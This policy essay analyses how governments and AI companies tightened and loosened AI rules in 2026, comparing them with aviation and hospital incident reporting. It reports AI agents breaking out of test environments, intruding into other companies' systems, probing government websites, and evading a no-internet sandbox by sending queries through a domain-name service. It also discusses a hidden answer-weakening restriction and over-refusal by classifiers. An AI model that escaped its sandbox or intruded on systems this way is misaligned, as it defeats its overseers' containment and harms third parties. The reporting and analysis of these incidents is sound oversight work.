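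On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, raised one concern that favours stricter controls and one that favours looser ones. OpenAI had apparently failed to notice and stop its models in time, and safeguards on AI models could also block people defending a network. Hugging Face had run into the second problem. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), American models refused some of its requests because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so it turned to a Chinese model. In this case, overly strict safeguards had harmed a named company whose chief executive was willing to talk to reporters.

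In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for experts to brief colleagues. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". By 4 December none of the main federal proposals on advanced AI had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer.

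### Why the lesser event drew the stronger response

| | Fable 5 bypass, June | Hugging Face break-in, July |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | None reported | Intrusions into other companies' systems |
| How officials heard | Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary | Public statements by the companies |
| Could the model still do harm? | Yes, if customers misused it | The test was over, but others like it could follow |
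| Power ready to use | Export licence for a named model | None designed for a company's internal tests |
| Response | Controls within about a day, withdrawn after 18 days | Letters, a Senate investigation and a bill |

The July event did more harm, but the June event might have looked more dangerous because Fable 5 was on general sale and officials believed customers could turn it into a weapon.

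Blame avoidance would predict this difference. After Jassy's call, Bessent knew about a specific weakness in a product that anyone could buy. If a customer had then used it in a serious attack, reporters would have asked what Bessent had done with the warning. The British police faced the same question when a registered sex offender attacked again. In July no official had approved OpenAI's test, and the company was plainly responsible. But an official who cared only about preventing harm might also have acted in June, when harm could still be prevented, and left the response in July to Congress.

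The way the government imposed the controls fits blame avoidance less well. Officials who fear blame usually spread a decision among several departments. Lutnick used an untried power, and Kessler told the House that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Security experts, foreign politicians and members of Congress criticized the decision at once. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), lawmakers told Lutnick that his action raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

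That criticism may have helped to end the controls. Like the AIDS patients of the 1980s, Anthropic's customers knew what they were missing. However, some companies may have complained less than they wanted to. The Next Web reported that industry representatives had told Politico that pressing the White House too hard might bring controls on their companies too. The electricity companies in Leaver's study could embarrass their commissioners fairly safely, but AI companies had just seen the government impose controls on one of them.

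Security officials were worried before Amazon's discovery. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. An administration official also told Axios that no rival model had yet reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the government left the others alone. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is roughly consistent with this, since Sol's scores on one hacking benchmark were close to those of an earlier version of Mythos.

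A security motive doesn't explain the breadth of the order. It shut out allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems, and barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Just Security quotes Ball calling the move "baffling" when the administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China.

Others suspected that the government wanted to punish a critic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. After the June controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they proved the Pentagon right. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a real security measure would also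 have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since the same technique worked on it.

Later events weaken this explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat next to Trump at a summit on 17 June, and nine days later his company was holding back its best model at the government's request. When Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July, the government had an obvious pretext to reimpose the controls but did not use it. Hostility may still have affected how the government acted, since it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline but only made a request of OpenAI. However, OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a reason to agree.

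Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed a lack of preparation, telling Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Ball, who wrote Trump's AI plan, called the government's concerns legitimate but thought it was probably overreacting. Neither is neutral, since Khan served the previous administration and Ball was about to join OpenAI. Khan also described the government's actions as an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but that description was wrong within two weeks.

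Separate evidence supports their main point. The process that Trump ordered on 2 June did not exist ten days later. The export-control bureau had also gone longer without blacklisting a foreign organisation than at any time since 2008. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July cites press reports of dysfunction and low morale at the bureau.

Inexperienced officials can overreact even when they aren't worried about the consequences for themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards are dangerously weak, and that testers would certainly find a bypass like Amazon's if they were. If testers would also find such a bypass in 90% of well-protected models, Amazon's report should raise the officials' estimate only to 11%, which is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If officials believe testers would find one in only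 10% of well-protected models, their estimate would rise to 53%. Many security experts told Fortune's reporters that every current model is open to some kind of bypass. Officials who did not know this could sincerely have mistaken a routine finding for an alarming one.

The government had its own experts to consult. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told the House that assessing models was CAISI's job. If CAISI already held that view of the safeguards on 12 June, Lutnick either did not ask for it or overruled it, and inexperience would be a poor excuse. Bailey noted that a month after the controls, the government had still not officially explained why it had imposed or lifted them.

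Poor preparation explains the inconsistency of the responses better than it explains the strictness of the June one. The FDA also lacked procedures when whistleblowers warned it about Abbott's formula factory, but it did nothing for months. In June a prominent executive took the warning straight to a senior official who was already worried, and the government had a power it could use the same day. In July it had no such power over a company's internal tests. These differences probably account for most of the contrast. Blame avoidance is still a plausible reason for the speed in June, and a more plausible one for the White House's insistence that it had approved nothing.

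### Europe eases and California restricts

The European Union relaxed its AI rules six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing was a coincidence. The European Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025, arguing that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply. The amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into products already covered by EU safety law have until August 2028. The amendment also softens a duty to teach staff about AI.

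As with America's salmonella limit and food tracing rule, the industry won more time to comply. But European lawmakers kept the August 2026 deadline for telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and they banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. People in those images can identify themselves as victims, while someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never find out. This could help explain why lawmakers added the ban but delayed the rules for hiring programs. Another possible reason is that the ban needs no new technical standard.

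California's response to Waymo, a driverless taxi company, was quicker and narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

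The incident had revealed a specific fault, and the state restricted the cars where that fault was most dangerous, which looks more like learning than panic. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But if its cars are also safer on freeways, the restriction puts some passengers at higher risk because they now travel there with human drivers. The overall figure doesn't show whether the cars are safer there, and the regulator has reason to want separate evidence for roads where a mistake happens at high speed.

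### Conditions that AI shares with other sectors

AI regulation shares many of the conditions that widened regulatory swings in finance, drugs and food, but only some of those that narrowed them.

| Condition | Seen in | Effect on swings | AI regulation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few years of relevant data | New technologies generally | Wider | Shares it, because models change faster than records build up |
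| Crude tests of danger | The threshold model | Wider | Shares it. Companies have only begun to draft a common scale for rating bypasses |
| One leadership can change the rules | US bank rules | Wider | Shares it in Washington, much less in the EU |
| Industry can weaken a rule before it starts | US food rules | Wider | Shares it. The EU postponed its rules, and Trump cut the review window |
| People harmed by strict decisions don't know it | Drug approval | Wider, towards strictness | Shares it only in part, because users notice when a model refuses or disappears |
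| Regular official testing | Ground beef | Narrower | Shares it in part. CAISI tests models, but companies take part voluntarily |
| Large companies want to keep the rule | Ground beef, British food law | Narrower | Unclear. Several AI companies want federal rules, but none has had to live with one |
| Officials can act after approval | US drug law since 2007 | Narrower | Shares it for models that run on a company's own servers |

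The last condition separates AI most clearly from drugs. The FDA has reason to wait before approving a drug because withdrawing one can take years, as it did with Avastin. Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers in less than five hours and restored them within a day of getting permission. If officials can undo a release that quickly, they can allow it on weaker evidence and watch what happens. They can also impose a ban on weaker evidence, because a ban seems just as easy to undo, but people who rely on the model go without it until the ban is lifted. Neither argument works for models whose weights (the numbers that make them run) anyone can download, since no government can recall the copies.

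## How AI companies tighten and relax their own rules

An AI company can adjust its own safeguards every few weeks, while a government needs a letter, a vote or a court ruling to change what an AI model may do. A company that measured how often its rules were too strict and how often they were too loose could therefore correct most mistakes before they led to swings. AI companies publish only some of these measurements, so outsiders can usually see that a rule has changed but not whether the change was right.

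### How a safety margin works

The classifiers on Fable 5 check each request and the model's reply. Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block anything clearly harmful, such as a request to chain several software exploits together. They also block requests that either an attacker or a defender might make, such as a search for flaws in a program, and a safety margin of requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless.

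The margin guards against people who disguise what they want. Suppose harmless requests score N(0,1), as in the threshold model, and dangerous ones score N(4,1). With the threshold at 2, the classifier misses 2.3% of dangerous requests and blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. If someone finds a wording that lowers every dangerous request's score by 1, the classifier misses 16% of them. With the threshold at 1, it would miss only 2.3% of the reworded requests, but it would block 16% of harmless requests whether or not anyone had found such a wording.

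Dangerous requests are also rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests blocks about 100 of them for every dangerous one it stops, so almost everyone it blocks has done nothing wrong.

When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable Anthropic model answers instead. This lowers *R*, the harm from a restrictive error, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. A company can therefore justify a stricter threshold than a drug regulator, whose refusal may leave a patient with no treatment. The difference is not always small, though. A programmer halfway through a long debugging job may notice the change, even if someone asking what a blood test means hardly will.

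### Fable 5 from June to August

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with an unusually wide safety margin for cybersecurity, and blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. But medicine depends on much of the same knowledge. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

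Anthropic chose such a broad block partly out of caution and partly to launch sooner. It wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Strict safeguards let Anthropic sell the model sooner, so they are poor evidence that it put safety ahead of sales.

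Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers to requests connected with building advanced AI models, without any notice to the user. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers began to protest within hours of the launch, and the next day the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, as its limits on hacking and biology already were.

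The reversal let users find out when the rule had affected them, but it did not loosen the rule. Without the change, a researcher who received a weakened answer would not have known, like a patient who never hears about a blocked drug, and Anthropic would have lost the complaints that reveal a classifier's mistakes. Secrecy does have an advantage, since a visible refusal helps a determined rule-breaker find wording that works. But Anthropic is unlikely to have learned anything new about that risk overnight. It had learned how angry its users were, which is some evidence, though crude, of how much the rule burdened them.

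Anthropic then made the safeguards stricter. While the government's export controls kept Fable 5 offline, the company trained a classifier against the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic put the classifier's success rate at over 99%, but only for that technique. It did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier would flag.

According to Anthropic, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. If that is right, the company made Fable 5 less useful to close a gap that endangered almost nobody. It had a strong reason to do so because officials were keeping its best models off the market. The change may still have made sense on safety grounds if attackers could have developed a worse attack from the same technique.

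On 7 August the company loosened its biology safeguards. It had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 itself should now answer far more questions about symptoms and lab results. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on Fable 5.

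A better classifier may not distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker, because both can ask the same question in the same words. Knowing who is asking helps more, and Anthropic has started a programme that verifies life science professionals and loosens safeguards for them on several of its models.

### Planned loosening or the start of a swing?

Anthropic had signalled the August change when it launched Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, told Goldman that day that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was already working on improvements. It had also doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Complaints may have affected how quickly Anthropic loosened the rules, but it had already planned to loosen them.

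The June tightening applied to cybersecurity and the August loosening to biology. Someone looking only at the total number of blocked requests might see a rise and then a fall, and mistake two separate decisions for a swing.

It is harder to tell whether the biology classifier became more accurate or merely more lenient, because users would notice the same improvement either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first version blocked 90% of harmless biology questions and missed one dangerous request in 2,000. Cutting those blocks by 85% would leave 13.5% of harmless questions blocked. If *d* were 2 and Anthropic had only raised the threshold, the classifier would now miss about 18% of dangerous requests. To keep missing just one in 2,000, it would need to separate harmless from dangerous requests far better, with a *d* of about 4.4.

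Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but it gave no figure for how often either version missed them. The most useful evidence would be the share of dangerous requests that each version misses in the same test, including requests that testers have tried to disguise. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could run such a test without publishing the questions.

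It would also help to know whether Anthropic had written down in June what result would justify loosening. If it chose that criterion only after users complained, the case that the loosening was planned is weaker. Even then, one loosening would not be an oscillation.

### Users in distress and reports to the police

OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025 for people who talk to ChatGPT about their mental health. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) records that after criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, the company changed its answers to questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks. The parents of a teenager also sued the company. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of mental health concerns. He said this had made it less useful to many people without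 such problems, and that new tools would let the company safely relax most of the restrictions.

Altman described a planned loosening based on better tools. Checking that claim is harder than checking a biology classifier because the harm happens outside the conversation. OpenAI can see when a user cancels a subscription, but it may never learn that a conversation made someone's crisis worse.

Reporting users to the police raises the opposite problem. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account the previous year but had not alerted the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting. It then told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account. OpenAI was in the same position as British police after a registered sex offender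 attacked again.

Fear of blame would lead a company to lower its threshold for reporting users to the police. A lower threshold may also be right, since a missed attack can kill many people. If the threshold is too low, the police question users over violent fiction or a bad joke, and those users have little reason to make it public. Users complain to the company within minutes when a request is refused, but OpenAI would probably have to ask the police how many of its reports were groundless.

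### Four pauses in training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their own research. Most of the work they paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Pause | What stopped | Reason given | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
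| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its own models' unauthorised actions during tests | Most outgoing internet traffic blocked by default |
| OpenAI, September to 23 October | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | An agent got out of a closed test | No internet access for the most advanced training |
| Anthropic, from late November | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | Still under way |

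OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first set of changes. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools and concentrated on those it considered riskiest. It now requires automated monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

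The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. It also protects people who stop a run over a false alarm, because they can point to the rule. Checklists protected Britain's probation officers in a similar way.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on the company's own technical report, describes several signs of models breaking out of their test environments that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough. Other companies may suffer the damage when a training run goes wrong, while OpenAI pays for every hour it pauses one. This gives a company reason to be too lax until an incident becomes public.

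*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also pointed to an unreleased model, Astra, that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. But the pause began in late July, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion about Astra to the night of 6 August. The Hugging Face break-in therefore explains the start of the pause better than Astra does, though Astra may explain why some restrictions lasted longer.

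The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI stopped work with its most capable models until it could close the gap and test the system again.

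Asking a chatbot questions is a minor offence compared with a break-in, but it exposed a hole in defences that OpenAI had just rebuilt. One would expect a company that was learning to respond strongly to a minor but revealing event. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, on the same day it announced the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again.

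The September escape suggests that OpenAI had tightened too little in August or restarted too early. Its second pause was therefore probably not an overreaction, even though two pauses and two restarts within about three months look like oscillation. The company resumed on 23 October with internet access barred for its most advanced training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had used its strongest models to attack the new defences.

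Anthropic's summer pause became public in the week of 2 September. As with OpenAI's first pause, outsiders learned of it only afterwards, so it could not have calmed anyone while it lasted, though it could still earn the company credit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival. Unlike Weaver's politicians, who mainly wanted to avoid blame, these companies may also want credit.

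Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions". More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

### Commitments that a company can rewrite

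Both companies also have written rules for dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describe levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. A company that decides this in advance does not have to improvise under pressure the way American officials did in June.

In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model, as its framework required, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. No one had reported harm from Astra at that point, but OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less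 than three weeks earlier, so it may have applied the rule more carefully than it would have in a quiet year.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted bypasses, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and one of them copied an incident the company already knew about, so they may not reveal how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

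OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first get in users' way more than it intended in the long term, and planned to adjust them later. Anthropic had done the same with Fable 5. Both companies have reason to launch this way because, in a new model's first weeks, its dangers are least understood and journalists pay it the most attention.

The weakness of such frameworks is that the same company writes the levels, decides whether a model has reached them and can change the framework. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company said the new version would cover both training and release, which could make it stricter.

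Earlier revisions made the companies' safety commitments easier to relax. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing partly that stopping would do little good if competitors carried on.

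Anthropic's argument has some merit. If other companies will build an equally dangerous model a few months later, one company's pause prevents less harm, so the best threshold for pausing is higher. But every company can reason this way at the same time, so all of them could relax their rules without anyone having learned that the models were safer.

A few months after weakening that promise, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model until January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

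A six-week delay can slow AI progress by only a few days, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and work at other companies continue. If the purpose was to give the world more time, the delay achieves very little. If it was to strengthen security before a more capable model exists, the delay should be judged by how much Anthropic's engineers finish by January rather than by the forecast. Such a delay would also appeal to a company worried about future blame, since it is easy to explain to the public and gives up little ground to rivals.

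### Why companies see different errors

AI companies hear about restrictive errors much sooner than most regulators, because a user whose request is refused can try it on a competitor's model and post both answers online. Permissive errors are harder to see, because an attacker who gets useful help has no reason to report it and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Companies do look for patterns of misuse in past conversations, but the damage happens outside them. In ordinary weeks, therefore, the evidence that reaches a lab's policy team mostly favours looser rules, which puts the team in much the same position as Leaver's utility commissioners.

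Competition adds to the pressure to loosen rules, because frustrated customers can leave, as Hugging Face did when it switched to a Chinese model. Lawsuits, hostile headlines and the risk of another government ban push companies to tighten them, but these threats are strongest just after an incident. If a company responded only to such pressures, its rules would be strictest after a launch or a scandal and then loosen gradually until something went wrong. Rules that loosen because classifiers are improving would follow a similar path at first, but stop loosening once accuracy stopped improving.

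Users also differ in how loudly they complain. The hidden limit on AI research affected very little traffic, yet Anthropic made it visible within a day of protests from well-known researchers. People with ordinary questions about biology waited more than eight weeks for a fix. Making a restriction visible is much simpler than making a classifier accurate, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic serves famous users first. But a company that relied on complaints alone would learn far more about the needs of programmers with large followings than about those of nurses or students.

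### What companies do after incidents

The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI are well documented because both companies are famous. Popchanovska and colleagues studied a much wider range of incidents, using 9,705 entries from three public databases. For each entry, they used a language model to extract from one news article what anyone had done in response. They found at least one response in 6,902 entries and could classify 6,893 of them.

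| Response | Share of classified entries, across the three databases |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators acted | 33.5–44.6% |
| Someone investigated the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Someone restricted the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Someone publicly denied responsibility or refused to act | 3.3–4.4% |

One entry can appear in several rows. The language model found no response in another 2,803 entries, some of which may not describe a real AI incident. Including those, between about 14% and 18% of all entries led to a reported restriction. This is some evidence that AI incidents don't routinely bring stricter rules, even when they reach the news.

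The low figure for denial is weak evidence that companies accept blame. Popchanovska and colleagues counted only explicit denials and reported cases of avoidance, and a company that keeps quiet until interest fades seldom gives reporters anything to write about. Their method also misses most of what happened with Fable 5's classifiers, since companies usually make technical fixes in private. A reported response may also be only an announcement.

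Sorting the responses also involves judgement. When two people independently labelled the same 300 entries, both applied about two-thirds of the labels that either one used. The language model's labels matched each person's more often than the two people's matched each other, so the model's labels are usable for broad totals, though they may contain some of the same mistakes as the people's.

For regulatory swings, the study's most important limitation is that it used only one article per incident in each database, usually the first. An early report may include the fact that a company disabled a feature, but not that the company restored it six months later. A new study could check a few hundred of the restrictions after a year, recording whether each was still in place and what the company had learned in the meantime.

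## Investigation and reporting that separate learning from punishment

The people who know most about a failure usually have the most to lose by describing it. An engineer at an AI company who admits leaving a gap in a test environment gives employers, reporters and lawyers evidence to use against them. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century through no-blame investigations, which look only for causes and are kept separate from decisions about punishment or liability.

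### What happens after an air crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules and licenses pilots, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one political party.

An airline must notify the board of an accident at once and preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records. The board then sends specialists in subjects such as engines, weather and air traffic control. It usually asks the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to help, because they know the aircraft best. They can suggest findings but have no vote, and the board keeps out their lawyers and insurers. It normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month and the final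 report, with the probable cause, a year or two later.

The National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone, ground an airline or write a rule. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's final report as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. Families can still sue the airline, and the FAA can still suspend a pilot, but they have to make their own case.

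The NTSB can recommend changes. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, across all kinds of transport, and by its own count recipients have acted favourably on more than 80%. That figure slightly overstates the board's success, because the board decides what counts as favourable, and a new checklist counts as much as a refit of every aircraft in the country.

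Expensive recommendations can go unadopted for decades. The board first called for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding in 1970. Congress required them in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Romano complained that legislators in a crisis adopt whatever proposals advocates have ready. In this case the proposal came from people who had studied earlier crashes, but Congress passed it only after another crash. Delays still happen. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reported that the board's chair was asking Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures.

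### Reporting mistakes that did no harm

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

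The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit them.

Experienced pilots and controllers working for NASA read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details. They return the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamped with the date, as proof of reporting. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the hazard, and publishes a selection of the anonymous reports in a database.

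The date stamp can protect the sender from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who reported to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the person must not have had a violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

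NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and more than 8,000 a month in recent years, with more than two million in total. The waiver explains some of this growth, since a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed an error has a strong reason to file. Such reports can still be useful, but the scheme probably receives more reports of errors that someone else might have noticed than of errors that no one else could have.

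Denmark provides the best-known test of removing the threat of punishment. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported letting two aircraft get too close risked a penalty, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases involving accidents, sabotage, alcohol or drugs. Officials who leaked a report could be punished.

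Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year. Reports of aircraft getting too close rose about threefold, from about 15 the year before to between 40 and 50. People often compare the 15 with the 980, which included every kind of problem. The law ended the threat of punishment and the press's access at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which had discouraged controllers more.

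In the Netherlands, by contrast, prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court after a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. The controllers' representatives said that incident reports then fell by about half. The representatives were campaigning against the prosecution, but their figure fits the Danish one.

### An investigator for England's hospitals

Hospitals have more accidents than airlines, and their staff have the same reasons to keep quiet. In 2017 England set up a national health safety investigator modelled on Britain's air accident investigators. In October 2023 it became an independent body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with powers to enter hospitals, take documents and require people to answer questions.

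Parliament protected what people tell these investigators. It is a crime to pass a nurse's interview to the nurse's employer, a professional regulator or the patient's family. HSSIB may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients. Others, including coroners, need a High Court order to obtain it, and the court must weigh the interests of justice against the damage to future investigations. Recipients of HSSIB's recommendations must reply in writing, as in American aviation.

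HSSIB's report *Recommendations but no action* (2024) found that hospitals receive so many recommendations from so many organisations, often without costs or priorities, that they struggle to act on them. Penny Dash's 2025 review for the government found too many overlapping safety bodies and proposed moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission. The commission inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, so the move would put the investigators inside the organisation that staff have most reason to fear. The legal protection could survive the move, but the FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that staff would also have to trust that protection. Neither publication measured whether the investigations had reduced harm to patients.

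### More reports or fewer accidents

The number of reports can rise whether a system is becoming safer or more dangerous, because it equals the amount of activity, times the mistakes per unit of activity, times the share of mistakes that people report. Suppose air traffic controllers handle a million flights, make one mistake per thousand flights, and report 10% of their mistakes. They file 100 reports. If better procedures then halve the mistakes to 500, and protection from punishment raises the reported share to 60%, they file 300. They would also file 300 if mistakes stayed at 1,000 and the reported share rose to 30%.

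Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting*, found that English hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have staff with a better opinion of the reporting culture. They found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. The study is evidence that reporting depends on trust, but it does not show whether reporting saves lives, because death rates are a crude measure of safety.

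Airline travel has become much safer since 1976, and American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash before January 2025. But in that time airlines also installed collision alarms and ground-warning systems and changed how they train crews. No country had these improvements without near-miss reports, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Airports have fixed individual hazards after reports, which is good evidence that the scheme is useful but doesn't show how many deaths it prevented.

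The question is even harder to answer when accidents are rare. If a country averages one fatal crash every ten years, the chance of going twenty years without one is e^(−2), or about 14%, even if safety hasn't improved. It would take about thirty years without a crash to bring that chance down to 5%, and Denmark's reform is only 25 years old.

Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness, but more severely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in entries can come from more harm per use, more use, or more press coverage. Driverless cars are an exception because companies testing them in California must report both collisions and miles driven. In the main media-based database, entries about driverless cars appeared on average 170 days after the event.

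### Protecting the careless

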